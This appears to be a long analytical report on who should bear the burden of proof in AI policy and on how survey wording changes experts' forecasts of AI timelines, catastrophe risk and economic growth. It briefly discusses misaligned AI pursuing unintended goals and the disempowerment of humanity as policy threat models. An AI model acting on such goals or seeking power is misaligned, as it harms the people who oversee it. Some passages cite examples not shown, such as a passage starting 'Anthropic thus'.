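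People can agree on the risk from AI and still disagree about who has the burden of proof. Suppose two ministers are considering an 18-month delay to a new generation of AI, and they agree that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 3% to 2%. The health minister is thinking of patients who need new drugs, and considers a catastrophe 50 times as bad as the delay. The defense minister also counts the future people who would never live, and considers it 1,000 times as bad. The delay is worthwhile if the reduction in risk multiplied by this ratio is more than 1. The health minister gets 0.5 (0.01 × 50) and opposes the delay, while the defense minister gets 10 (0.01 × 1,000) and supports it.

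Both ministers estimate that the delay would cut the risk by 1 percentage point. The health minister opposes the delay but would change her mind if somebody showed that it would cut the risk by more than 2 points, so she places the burden of proof on those who want it. The defense minister supports the delay but would change his mind if somebody showed that it would cut the risk by less than 0.1 points, so he places the burden on the developers. Each can truthfully say that the other side hasn't proved its case. Further research would bring them to agree only if it raised their shared estimate above 2 points or lowered it below 0.1.

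If people agreed on how likely each outcome was and how good or bad it would be, they could compare the options directly and would not need a burden of proof. They agree on neither for AI, so the policy chosen can depend on who must justify what.

### The burden on those who predict a break

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) places the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion. He criticizes the version in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In one of Bostrom's models, the AI's intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. Thorstad assigns such claims a low prior probability and says their advocates must offer "many excellent reasons" to believe them, not just show that such growth is possible.

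He then argues that progress usually gets harder. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the US, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chipmakers had to spend far more on research to keep Moore's Law going from 1971 to 2014, because that research became eighteen times less productive. This undermines one of Bostrom's arguments, which treats the effort behind past improvements in computing as roughly constant. Constant effort would have meant that each improvement made the next one easier, but the steep rise in effort suggests that improvements became harder.

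This is a good objection to Bostrom's inference, but the low prior is easier to dispute. Someone who starts from Roodman's model of the long acceleration in world growth would not find further acceleration extraordinary, though Thorstad could reply that growth in output isn't growth in intelligence.

Many worries about AI also don't require an intelligence explosion. Thorstad welcomes arguments that don't rely on one, but says their advocates have more to prove. If AI improves slowly, rivals and governments have time to respond, so advocates must explain how it could still become dominant. If it has only ordinary abilities, such as hacking and persuasion, they must explain how these could destroy humanity or permanently limit its future. And if the danger is far off, they must explain why people should act now. Later generations may be richer and better informed, and today's safety methods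 may not work on their systems, just as methods for 1980s rule-based programs might be useless for today's models.

Leaving the problem to later generations is a proposal about what to do, so a low probability of an intelligence explosion isn't enough to support it. The proposal also depends on those generations having time to act and on waiting not making their task much harder.

Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that anyone who expects AGI soon has to defend several claims at once. Intelligence outside biology must be possible and recognizable, long-run history must be a guide to the future, and technology must keep progressing exponentially. If someone gave each claim an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true would be only 34% (0.7³). Anyone who calls AGI inevitable would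 need to be certain of all three.

This works well against claims of inevitability. It is weaker against a forecast that AI will probably transform the economy, because some of the requirements are stricter than that forecast needs. AI could do most jobs without anybody agreeing that it was intelligent, and progress would have to stay fast only until AI could do those jobs.

Skeptics who make forecasts must justify them too. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of exponential forecasts, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini report that internet use has reached about 92% in the US and is still rising. Modis offered his figure only as a rough illustration, but the error shows that predicting a slowdown also requires knowing at what level it will happen.

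Fisher and Severini also have a practical reason for demanding strong arguments. Companies and states that believe AGI is inevitable have a powerful incentive to build it first, and their race could make the belief come true. A high standard of proof leaves governments more room to choose a different course. But people who want limits on AI also fear such a race, so the same concern can support putting the burden of proof on the companies in the race.

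### The harm that restrictions could do

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, say the thesis of their Knight Columbia essay *AI as Normal Technology* is "as much a prescription as a prediction". As part of the prescription, they argue in the essay that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal.

They mainly oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI through licenses, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. Such limits would leave fewer companies in the market. If most products then relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines running Microsoft Windows. Fewer researchers would have the access they need to find such flaws. As training became cheaper, governments would also need harsher measures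 to enforce the limits.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight Columbia, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government owes a stronger justification when a measure acts on harms that haven't yet happened, restricts people other than those who would cause them, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification should be.

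Their best example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it to hide their messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. The hidden harm of a restriction is often the loss of something nobody has invented yet, so a comparison of known harms and benefits will tend to leave it out.

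Narayanan and Kapoor would instead make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. Many of their proposals, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI develops. They also recommend cautiously promoting open models, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

That recommendation conflicts with their principle that policies should remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They add that governments should be ready to change course, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Banning open models and promoting them both depend on a forecast, so by this principle both need a justification.

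In a June 2026 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, law professor Paul Ohm writes that the word "normal" puts the burden of proof "where it belongs", on those who expect AI to be unlike any earlier technology. He adds that people have survived a lot, so continuity seems the more reasonable bet. This has some force as an argument about what to believe. But whether a bet is reasonable also depends on the stakes, as the example of the walker's mushroom shows, and Ohm considers only the odds.

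### The burden on developers

One reason to place the burden on developers is that some harms can't be undone, whereas a delay can end at any time. Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of being safe, with a benefit of 1, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, with a harm of 5. Releasing it now is worth 0.4 on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5), which is better than never releasing it. If a year of testing would reveal whether it was dangerous but reduce the benefit by a tenth, waiting would be worth 0.81 on average (0.9 × 0.9), about twice as much.

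If the tests revealed nothing and the company released the system anyway, waiting would be worth only 0.31. The case for delay therefore depends on what people would learn or build in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about nonproliferation is relevant here, because a restriction that kept safety researchers away from the models would waste some of the time gained.

Environmental policy has a rule for irreversible harm, the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version lets regulators act before they are certain, but it doesn't shift the burden of proof. A group of scientists and activists went further in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, which puts that burden on whoever proposes an activity.

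The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the stronger version of the principle can contradict itself, because restrictions also create risks. A developer required to prove that an AI system is harmless before releasing it could ask regulators to prove that patients wouldn't die for lack of drugs the system might have discovered. The principle is a clear guide only when one possible harm is much worse or much harder to reverse than the other.

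Another reason to put the burden of proof on developers applies even when harm is reversible. Developers have most of the evidence, including the models, training records and internal test results. If outsiders had to prove danger, a company could protect itself by not looking for it. But no amount of testing can prove that a system will never do harm, so requiring certainty would amount to a ban. Developers can meet the burden only if somebody specifies how much evidence is enough.

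The AI Futures Project challenges a distinction that Narayanan and Kapoor use to make AI takeover look like a special case. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They say nuclear war is different, because its probability mostly reflects how unpredictable events are. They group catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) with the asteroid.

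The group replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter put it at 40% or more. Unknown facts could settle both questions, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI will pursue goals of its own. The group concludes that the two cases differ only in degree. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that risk either and AI might improve trust.

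The group also argues that the distinction would be a bad guide to policy even if it made sense. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two views of the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread, while "base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic eight days later. The group complains that people who are very uncertain about a danger often act as if they were certain of safety.

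One example can't show how often such warnings are right, and the group also mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. Still, the asteroid example supports the group's conclusion. Astronomers responded to a speculative 2% risk by measuring more carefully, and nobody suggested ignoring it because the true risk might be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on AI risks, so this part of the dispute is mostly about what to do until that research is done.

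Leaving a problem to later generations can make it harder to solve, even if they are richer and better informed. People now wish that their predecessors had prescribed fewer antibiotics, built more houses and started earlier on clean energy. Whether the same applies to AI depends on the policy measure. A particular safety technique may go out of date, but an agency with trained inspectors takes years to build and could adapt to new systems.

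Despite their disagreement, the AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies" and shares their support for transparency rules, incident reporting and international cooperation. Who bears the burden of proof matters most for measures that would help in one future and do harm in the other.

### The status quo as a tie-breaker

When neither side proves its case, a natural rule is to leave things as they are. Familiar arrangements have known problems, and replacing them takes effort. But people also favor the status quo for no good reason. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then offered to swap. About 90% kept whatever they had received, although the students who got mugs had no particular reason to prefer them.

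It isn't clear what leaving things as they are would mean for AI. Companies could carry on developing it as they do now, which would keep making it more capable, or they could pause, which would hold its abilities at their current level but change what companies do. Each side can therefore call its own course the default and demand that the other justify a change.

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a check for this kind of bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If people object to raising human intelligence with drugs or genetic engineering, but also think it would be bad to lower it, they imply that the present level is close to the best possible. That would be a surprising coincidence, so Bostrom and Ord ask such people to explain it. If the objectors can't, there is reason to suspect that they prefer the present level only because it is the present one.

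For people who want AI development to continue, the test is to vary its pace. Someone who says that halving the pace would be bad should also consider doubling it. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the current pace is about right. That pace results from chip supplies, investment and competition, and nobody chose it for its effect on society. Someone who would welcome a faster pace passes the test, but has to defend acceleration rather than rely on the status quo.

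For people who want a pause, the thing to vary is AI's level of ability. If more capable AI would be bad, would it be good to go back to the models of 2022? Those who say no have to explain why today's level happens to be the best. They can reasonably answer that millions of people have used today's models, so the dangers of these models are better known than those of the next generation. People have also come to rely on them, so removing them would be disruptive.

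That answer awkwardly raises the stopping point as people get used to more capable systems. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Someone who gives the same answer in 2026 would stop at a far higher level. This shift may be sensible learning from experience, or the bias that the test is meant to detect. Advocates of a pause can show that it is learning by saying in advance what evidence would persuade them to allow the next step.

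The test can't show which course is better. Someone who wants to keep things as they are may have excellent reasons, but under the test they have to give them, just as someone proposing a change would.

### Where institutions place the burden in late 2026

Some AI companies now accept part of the burden of proof, at least in principle. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September that labs may need to slow down when they can no longer confidently demonstrate that their systems are safe, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026). On this view, a lack of proof that a system is dangerous isn't enough to justify a lab in continuing.

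OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, turned this into a proposal on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would agree on these limits and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

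Under this proposal, a lab below a limit may carry on unless someone gives it a reason to stop. The burden of justification shifts to the lab when it reaches the limit, where it must stop unless it can make its case to whoever applies the shared standard. The proposal's effect therefore depends largely on where the limits are and who judges the safeguards.

The standard of proof would matter too. Suppose a lab reached a limit, and an outside reviewer concluded that its next system was probably safe but that the lab's evidence couldn't rule out a catastrophe. The lab would have met something like the civil standard but not the criminal one, so it could continue only if the shared rules required no more than the civil standard.

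Anthropic thus met something like the civil standard of proof but not the criminal one. METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason will weaken as the models improve, so Anthropic will need better evidence to support the same conclusion. In this case the company had to convince an outside reviewer and the public, but METR has no legal power to stop a release if it isn't convinced.

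Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to write the burden of justification into law. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported in September on their bill, which would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Developers could not make their case until a new federal agency was running, with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. They would then have to satisfy the agency that their systems were safe and secure.

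The ban on superintelligence is stricter, because no evidence of safety would lift it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A developer could still argue that a system falls outside the definition.

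This makes the bill's definition very important. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would ban. If so, the bill would restrict existing products because of what later ones might do. Kapoor and Narayanan demand a stronger justification for this kind of precaution. The sponsors could narrow the definition to their second category, AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. But regulators would find that much harder to test for, and might recognize such a system only after someone had built it.

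The bill also provides for up to 20 years in prison. To get a conviction, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system met the definition, even though developers would have had to satisfy the agency beforehand. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, so Sanders and Casar still have to persuade a majority to change the law.

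## How question wording changes survey estimates

People who disagree about AI policy often turn to surveys of AI researchers because no past case settles what to expect. But researchers give very different answers to questions that look almost the same, perhaps partly because the questions suggest different defaults.

Wording can change an answer in three ways. Suppose you ask a friend how long the drive to the coast takes. If you add "assuming the roads are clear", you have built a default into the question, and she should give a shorter time. If you first ask whether the drive takes more or less than five hours, she will probably give a longer time than if you had said two hours. Psychologists call this anchoring. If you ask how soon she could be on the beach, you have asked a different question, because she also has to park. Only anchoring is strictly a framing effect, a change in answers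 caused by a question's wording rather than its content.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in 2025.

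Grace and colleagues asked one randomly chosen group when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another group when machines could do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to consider only feasibility, not adoption. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average probability reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

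It is odd that the date for occupations is later, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines could do every task in 2047, they could presumably do every occupation by then too. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. If both questions are about the same event, it is a framing effect, but the questions also differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Their forecasts were therefore conditional on that assumption, while the people asked about occupations had to allow for wars, economic collapse and anything else that might stop research.

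That default can probably explain only part of the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that among people asked for the chance within 20 years, the mean raw answer was 34.7% for tasks and 12.3% for occupations. Suppose both milestones are really the same event, and a major disruption would rule it out for those 20 years. The default would then explain the whole gap only if respondents gave science about a 35% chance (12.3/34.7) of avoiding such a disruption. That seems far too pessimistic for AI researchers as a group.

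The order of the questions may also matter. People asked about all occupations had first predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may anchor on it when estimating a date for all occupations, while someone asked about "every task" may picture typical tasks.

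In the preprint of their paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that respondents may also have understood the questions differently, thinking of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or taking "full automation" to mean that employers had adopted the machines, despite instructions to the contrary. In that case, both dates could be reasonable. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of slow diffusion could expect capable machines in 2047 and automated workplaces in 2116.

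*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys, but nobody knows how much of the gap they explain. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning respondents to four versions of the survey, in which the occupation question either includes or omits the assumption about science and comes either before or after the questions about particular jobs. The 2023 survey changed all these things at once, so their effects can't be separated.

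### Asking for a year or a probability

Another comparison in the survey isolates the effect of wording much better, because Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two question formats. Half gave the probability that a milestone would be feasible within a fixed number of years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that can do every task, people who gave probabilities put the 50% point 34 years away, and people who gave years put it 17 years away.

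The typical answers, before any curve-fitting, show both effects of wording:

| Median answer in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

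Depending on the question's wording, a journalist could report that the typical researcher puts the chance of machines outperforming people at everything within 20 years at 50%, 30% or 2%. The 50% figure comes from asking for a year, the 30% figure from asking for a probability about tasks, and the 2% figure from asking for a probability about occupations.

The pattern also holds for narrower milestones. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median estimate was a 50% chance that retail sales work would be fully automated by 2043. According to Adamczewski, only about 15% of respondents who gave years put the 50% point in 2043 or later.

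The milestone is the same in both formats, so this comparison isolates the effect of the answer format. It doesn't show why the answers differ. People may be anchoring on the years or probabilities in the question. Or they may be responding to an assumption built into one of the formats. Anyone asked when the chance will reach 90% has to name a date, which assumes the milestone will become nearly certain, while someone asked for the chance within 20 years can answer 0%.

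Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally. Even the earlier dates may be too late for some milestones. In 2023, respondents estimated a 50% chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. About three years later, OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. A 50% estimate is not a firm prediction, but 27 years was about nine times the actual wait, while the two formats differ by a factor of two.

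Grace and colleagues also used the survey to estimate a date in a third way. They asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same average rate. The median projection was 19 years. This method makes a constant rate the default, although 60% of respondents thought their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time there and only 17% thought the first half was faster. If the 60% are right, the projection is too late, unless the last part of the problem is also the hardest.

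### The date that people quote

Readers rarely see all these figures. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave a date for either question. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. The usual summary, that experts expect human-level AI around 2047, therefore also depends on which date writers chose to report.

To reconcile the two wordings, Adamczewski pools the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight and takes the median. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. A single estimate makes it harder to choose whichever answer one prefers, but the equal weights are also a choice. If only one wording made respondents think about adoption, they were answering different questions, and 2073 isn't an estimate for either one.

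An average can also hide how divided people are. When asked about all occupations, one large cluster of respondents was nearly certain that full automation would be feasible by 2100, and another gave it almost no chance, so an average close to 50% describes hardly any of them. Part of this division may come from the wording, since half the respondents gave years and half gave probabilities. Adamczewski notes that some people might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" for this reason.

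Changes over time are easier to interpret than the dates themselves because AI Impacts keeps the questions nearly identical. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. The wording of these questions hadn't changed, so it can't have caused either shift, and researchers had probably become more impressed with AI. AI Impacts has since published its 2024 survey results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes the researchers' views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

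### Four questions about catastrophe

Wording changes had less effect on estimates of catastrophe. Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and randomly gave each person one of three versions of the question. They also asked everyone to assume that machines able to do every task would exist, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

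| Question in 2023 | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The long-run outcome is extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The first two versions differ only in the time limit, which changes the substance of the question. The mean was slightly lower with the limit, as it should be, because the version without it also covers catastrophes more than 100 years away.

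The version about losing control describes only some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so its probability should be no higher than the first version's. But its mean was 3.2 points higher, which is unlikely to be chance in groups of 661 and 1,321 people, and the 2022 survey found a difference in the same direction. Perhaps naming a cause makes a catastrophe easier to imagine, and so makes it seem more likely. The rise in the median from 5% to 10% may exaggerate the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers and 10% is often the next one up.

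The fourth question takes the existence of very capable machines as its default. That should, if anything, raise the chance of catastrophe, yet the mean estimate was the lowest of the four questions. Respondents may have assigned less probability to the worst outcome because they also had to assign some to four other outcomes. The question differed from the rest in too many ways to determine how much the default mattered.

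None of these figures is an estimate of extinction alone. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey points out that respondents may have been thinking mainly of outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. Anyone who cites the survey as showing a 5% chance of extinction is describing a narrower question than the one respondents answered.

### One in how many?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts, found a much larger effect when it surveyed 912 American college graduates from the general public. When asked for percentages, they gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100 and 2% that AI would cause its extinction by then.

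In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples of probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are respectively 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the first answers.

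The difference looks like anchoring because both questions were about the same event, but the institute changed the scale and added the examples at the same time. On a percentage scale, 1% feels tiny, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible might stop there. In odds, 1 in 100 feels large, and a list that includes lightning and presidents suggests much smaller numbers. The examples also act as a reference class by encouraging people to treat extinction as another freak event. To separate these effects, researchers could show the rare examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) to people answering in percentages, and show only common examples, such as a die landing on five, to people answering in odds.

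The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1 in 15 million for every period of nearly 80 years, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, whereas mammal species typically last about a million. The public's answers to either question may therefore be weak evidence of the actual risk.

This result would matter more if it also applied to experts, who did not take part in the follow-up. They would probably change their answers less, because many already have an estimate in mind, and superforecasters are used to working with small probabilities. But the effect was so large that even a weak version would matter. If the AI experts in the tournament had lowered their median of 3% by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the factor by which the public's AI estimate fell, it would have dropped to 1 in 20,000, a risk that a government might well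 treat differently.

AI Impacts doubts that respondents who answered 5% meant a tiny chance. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would more naturally write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which is hard to read as a confused attempt to report a tiny chance. Those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher answers, although they had probably seen more examples of rare events.

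The argument about whole numbers deals with rounding, but someone who wants to express "very unlikely" on a scale from 0 to 100 could still choose 5%. The last argument is also weak, since people who worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it. The large share of high answers is better evidence. In the first version of the extinction question, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. If everyone who answered below 10% really meant zero, the median would be zero, but the mean would still be at least 4.7% (0.47 × 10%). So this objection could undermine the survey's median, but not its finding that a large minority of AI researchers see a serious risk, unless those researchers' answers were inflated too.

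Examples don't always have such effects. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and gave a random half of respondents one extra example of such research, about bias in AI. Both groups gave practically the same answers. But adding an example to a familiar list is a much smaller change than giving people a new scale, and respondents only had to choose between options from "much less" to "much more".

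### Assuming that nobody intervenes

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a survey at Harvard in March 2026 that used AI Impacts' first question about extinction or disempowerment. The survey made its default, in the counterfactual sense, explicit by adding an instruction to the question: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention."

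The respondents were at a public talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across surveys taken before and after the talk. Their median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in 2023.

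Some of that difference could come from the instruction alone. Suppose a woman in the audience thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50% if governments don't intervene and 10% if they do, and that there is an 80% chance they will. She should answer 50% at Harvard but 18% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%) to the original question. Someone who quoted both answers could make it look as if she had changed her mind.

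But the instruction was only one of several differences. People who choose to attend a talk with that title are probably more worried than most, and AI had advanced a lot since 2023. AI Impacts also let people write any number, while Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Four of the seven began at 40% or higher, and the middle one was labeled "roughly a coin flip", an easy choice for somebody who had no idea. Someone who would have written one in a million had to tick the same box as someone who would have written 4%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that these differences limit the comparison.

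After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median rose to the 60–80% range. The change in wording can't explain this rise because the wording stayed the same, though some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and the rest didn't change them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, nobody gave a higher estimate and two gave a lower one. Ten people are too few to show how experts respond to such arguments, but the result fits the idea that people with settled views are harder to persuade.

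To isolate the effect of the default, Kestin and Soares would have had to give the instruction to a random half of the audience. That would have been easy, but with about 45 people in each half, only a large effect would have been distinguishable from chance.

### Changing only the reference class

None of these surveys shows whether experts forecast differently when they have different past cases in mind. A direct test would randomly divide AI researchers into groups and give each group a short passage. One passage would describe how factories adopted electric motors, another how the Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate, and another how predictions by early AI researchers failed. A control group would read about something unrelated. Everyone would then answer the same question in the same format, such as how likely the world economy is to grow by more than 30% in some year before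 2060.

The passages should all contain the same numbers or none. If only the one about motors mentioned a delay of 40 years, people might anchor on the number and ignore the comparison. The passages should also use facts that most respondents already know, because it is reasonable to change a forecast after learning something new. No passage should say that its example is the right one for AI, because the experiment would then be testing persuasion.

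An experiment comparing wordings of the growth question would not need a very large sample. In the 2023 survey, individual answers about extinction had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. If answers to the growth question varied as much, 300 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of a little over five points between two groups. AI Impacts has recruited more than enough researchers for that.

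If the groups gave different answers, survey estimates would partly depend on which past cases came to mind. If they gave the same answers, experts might have settled views, or might be reasoning from causes and paying little attention to history. Neither result would show which comparison is correct.

No published study appears to have tested whether giving AI experts a comparison beforehand changes their forecasts. The examples of lightning and presidents come closest, but only members of the public saw them, and the scale changed as well. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks experts how AI will compare with earlier technologies, but that comparison is part of the forecast, so the panel doesn't test the effect of supplying one beforehand.

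## How baselines and scenarios shape expert forecasts

The wording of a survey question, a graph shown beside it, or the set of futures respondents are asked to consider can all suggest a default. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed survey so far of what economists expect from AI, included both a graph and a set of futures. It asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public to forecast the US economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. Most respondents expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030 and the economy to grow much as before.

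### Much better AI, slightly faster growth

All respondents read three scenarios describing what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030 in research, creative work, business, robotics and software. The scenarios did not cover how widely AI would be adopted. For each scenario, respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts in 2030 would choose it most often as the best match for reality. They also forecast average yearly growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, both without assuming any scenario and assuming each one came true.

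| Scenario for 2030 | Software work AI can do | Economists' average probability | Growth forecast, 2025–2029 | Growth forecast, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | About half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | Any freelance job, at least as well as the best human | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
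| None assumed | – | – | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance, yet their median growth forecast for both periods was 2.5%, close to the latest five-year average of 2.4%. These forecasts are consistent, although Karger and colleagues describe an apparent tension between them. Weighting the three conditional forecasts by the scenarios' probabilities gives 2.5% for the first period and 2.6% for the second. The overall forecast is close to recent growth because the economists thought that even the rapid scenario would add only about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to growth compared with the slow one.

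In that scenario, AI shortens years of research to months or days, writes prize-worthy novels and runs companies as well as highly competent chief executives, while robots do housework and repairs in any home. Under these assumptions, the median forecast for annual growth in 2045–2049 was 3.5% among economists, 4.0% among superforecasters, 4.5% among the public and 5.3% among AI experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, the last ten-year period in which the US economy grew faster than 3.5% a year was 1992–2001. No group's median came near the 30% that defines explosive growth, though a quarter of the AI experts forecast 10% or more.

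The sample was small and probably not typical. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known, and the economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and region made little difference, but it couldn't correct for other traits that make someone willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI.

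### Which baseline?

Growth of 2.5% is ordinary compared with recent growth, but official forecasters expect growth to slow. Karger and colleagues collected nine other forecasts for 2025–2029 from government agencies, banks and other forecasters. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%. The two forecasts that extended to the late 2040s were 1.3% and 1.6%. Compared with those two, the economists expected about one percentage point more growth a year.

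One percentage point of annual growth makes a large difference over time. An economy that grows by 2.5% a year for 25 years ends up 85% larger, while one that grows by 1.5% ends up 45% larger. Depending on the baseline, a journalist could accurately report either that economists expect AI to leave growth where it is or that they expect much faster growth than official forecasters do.

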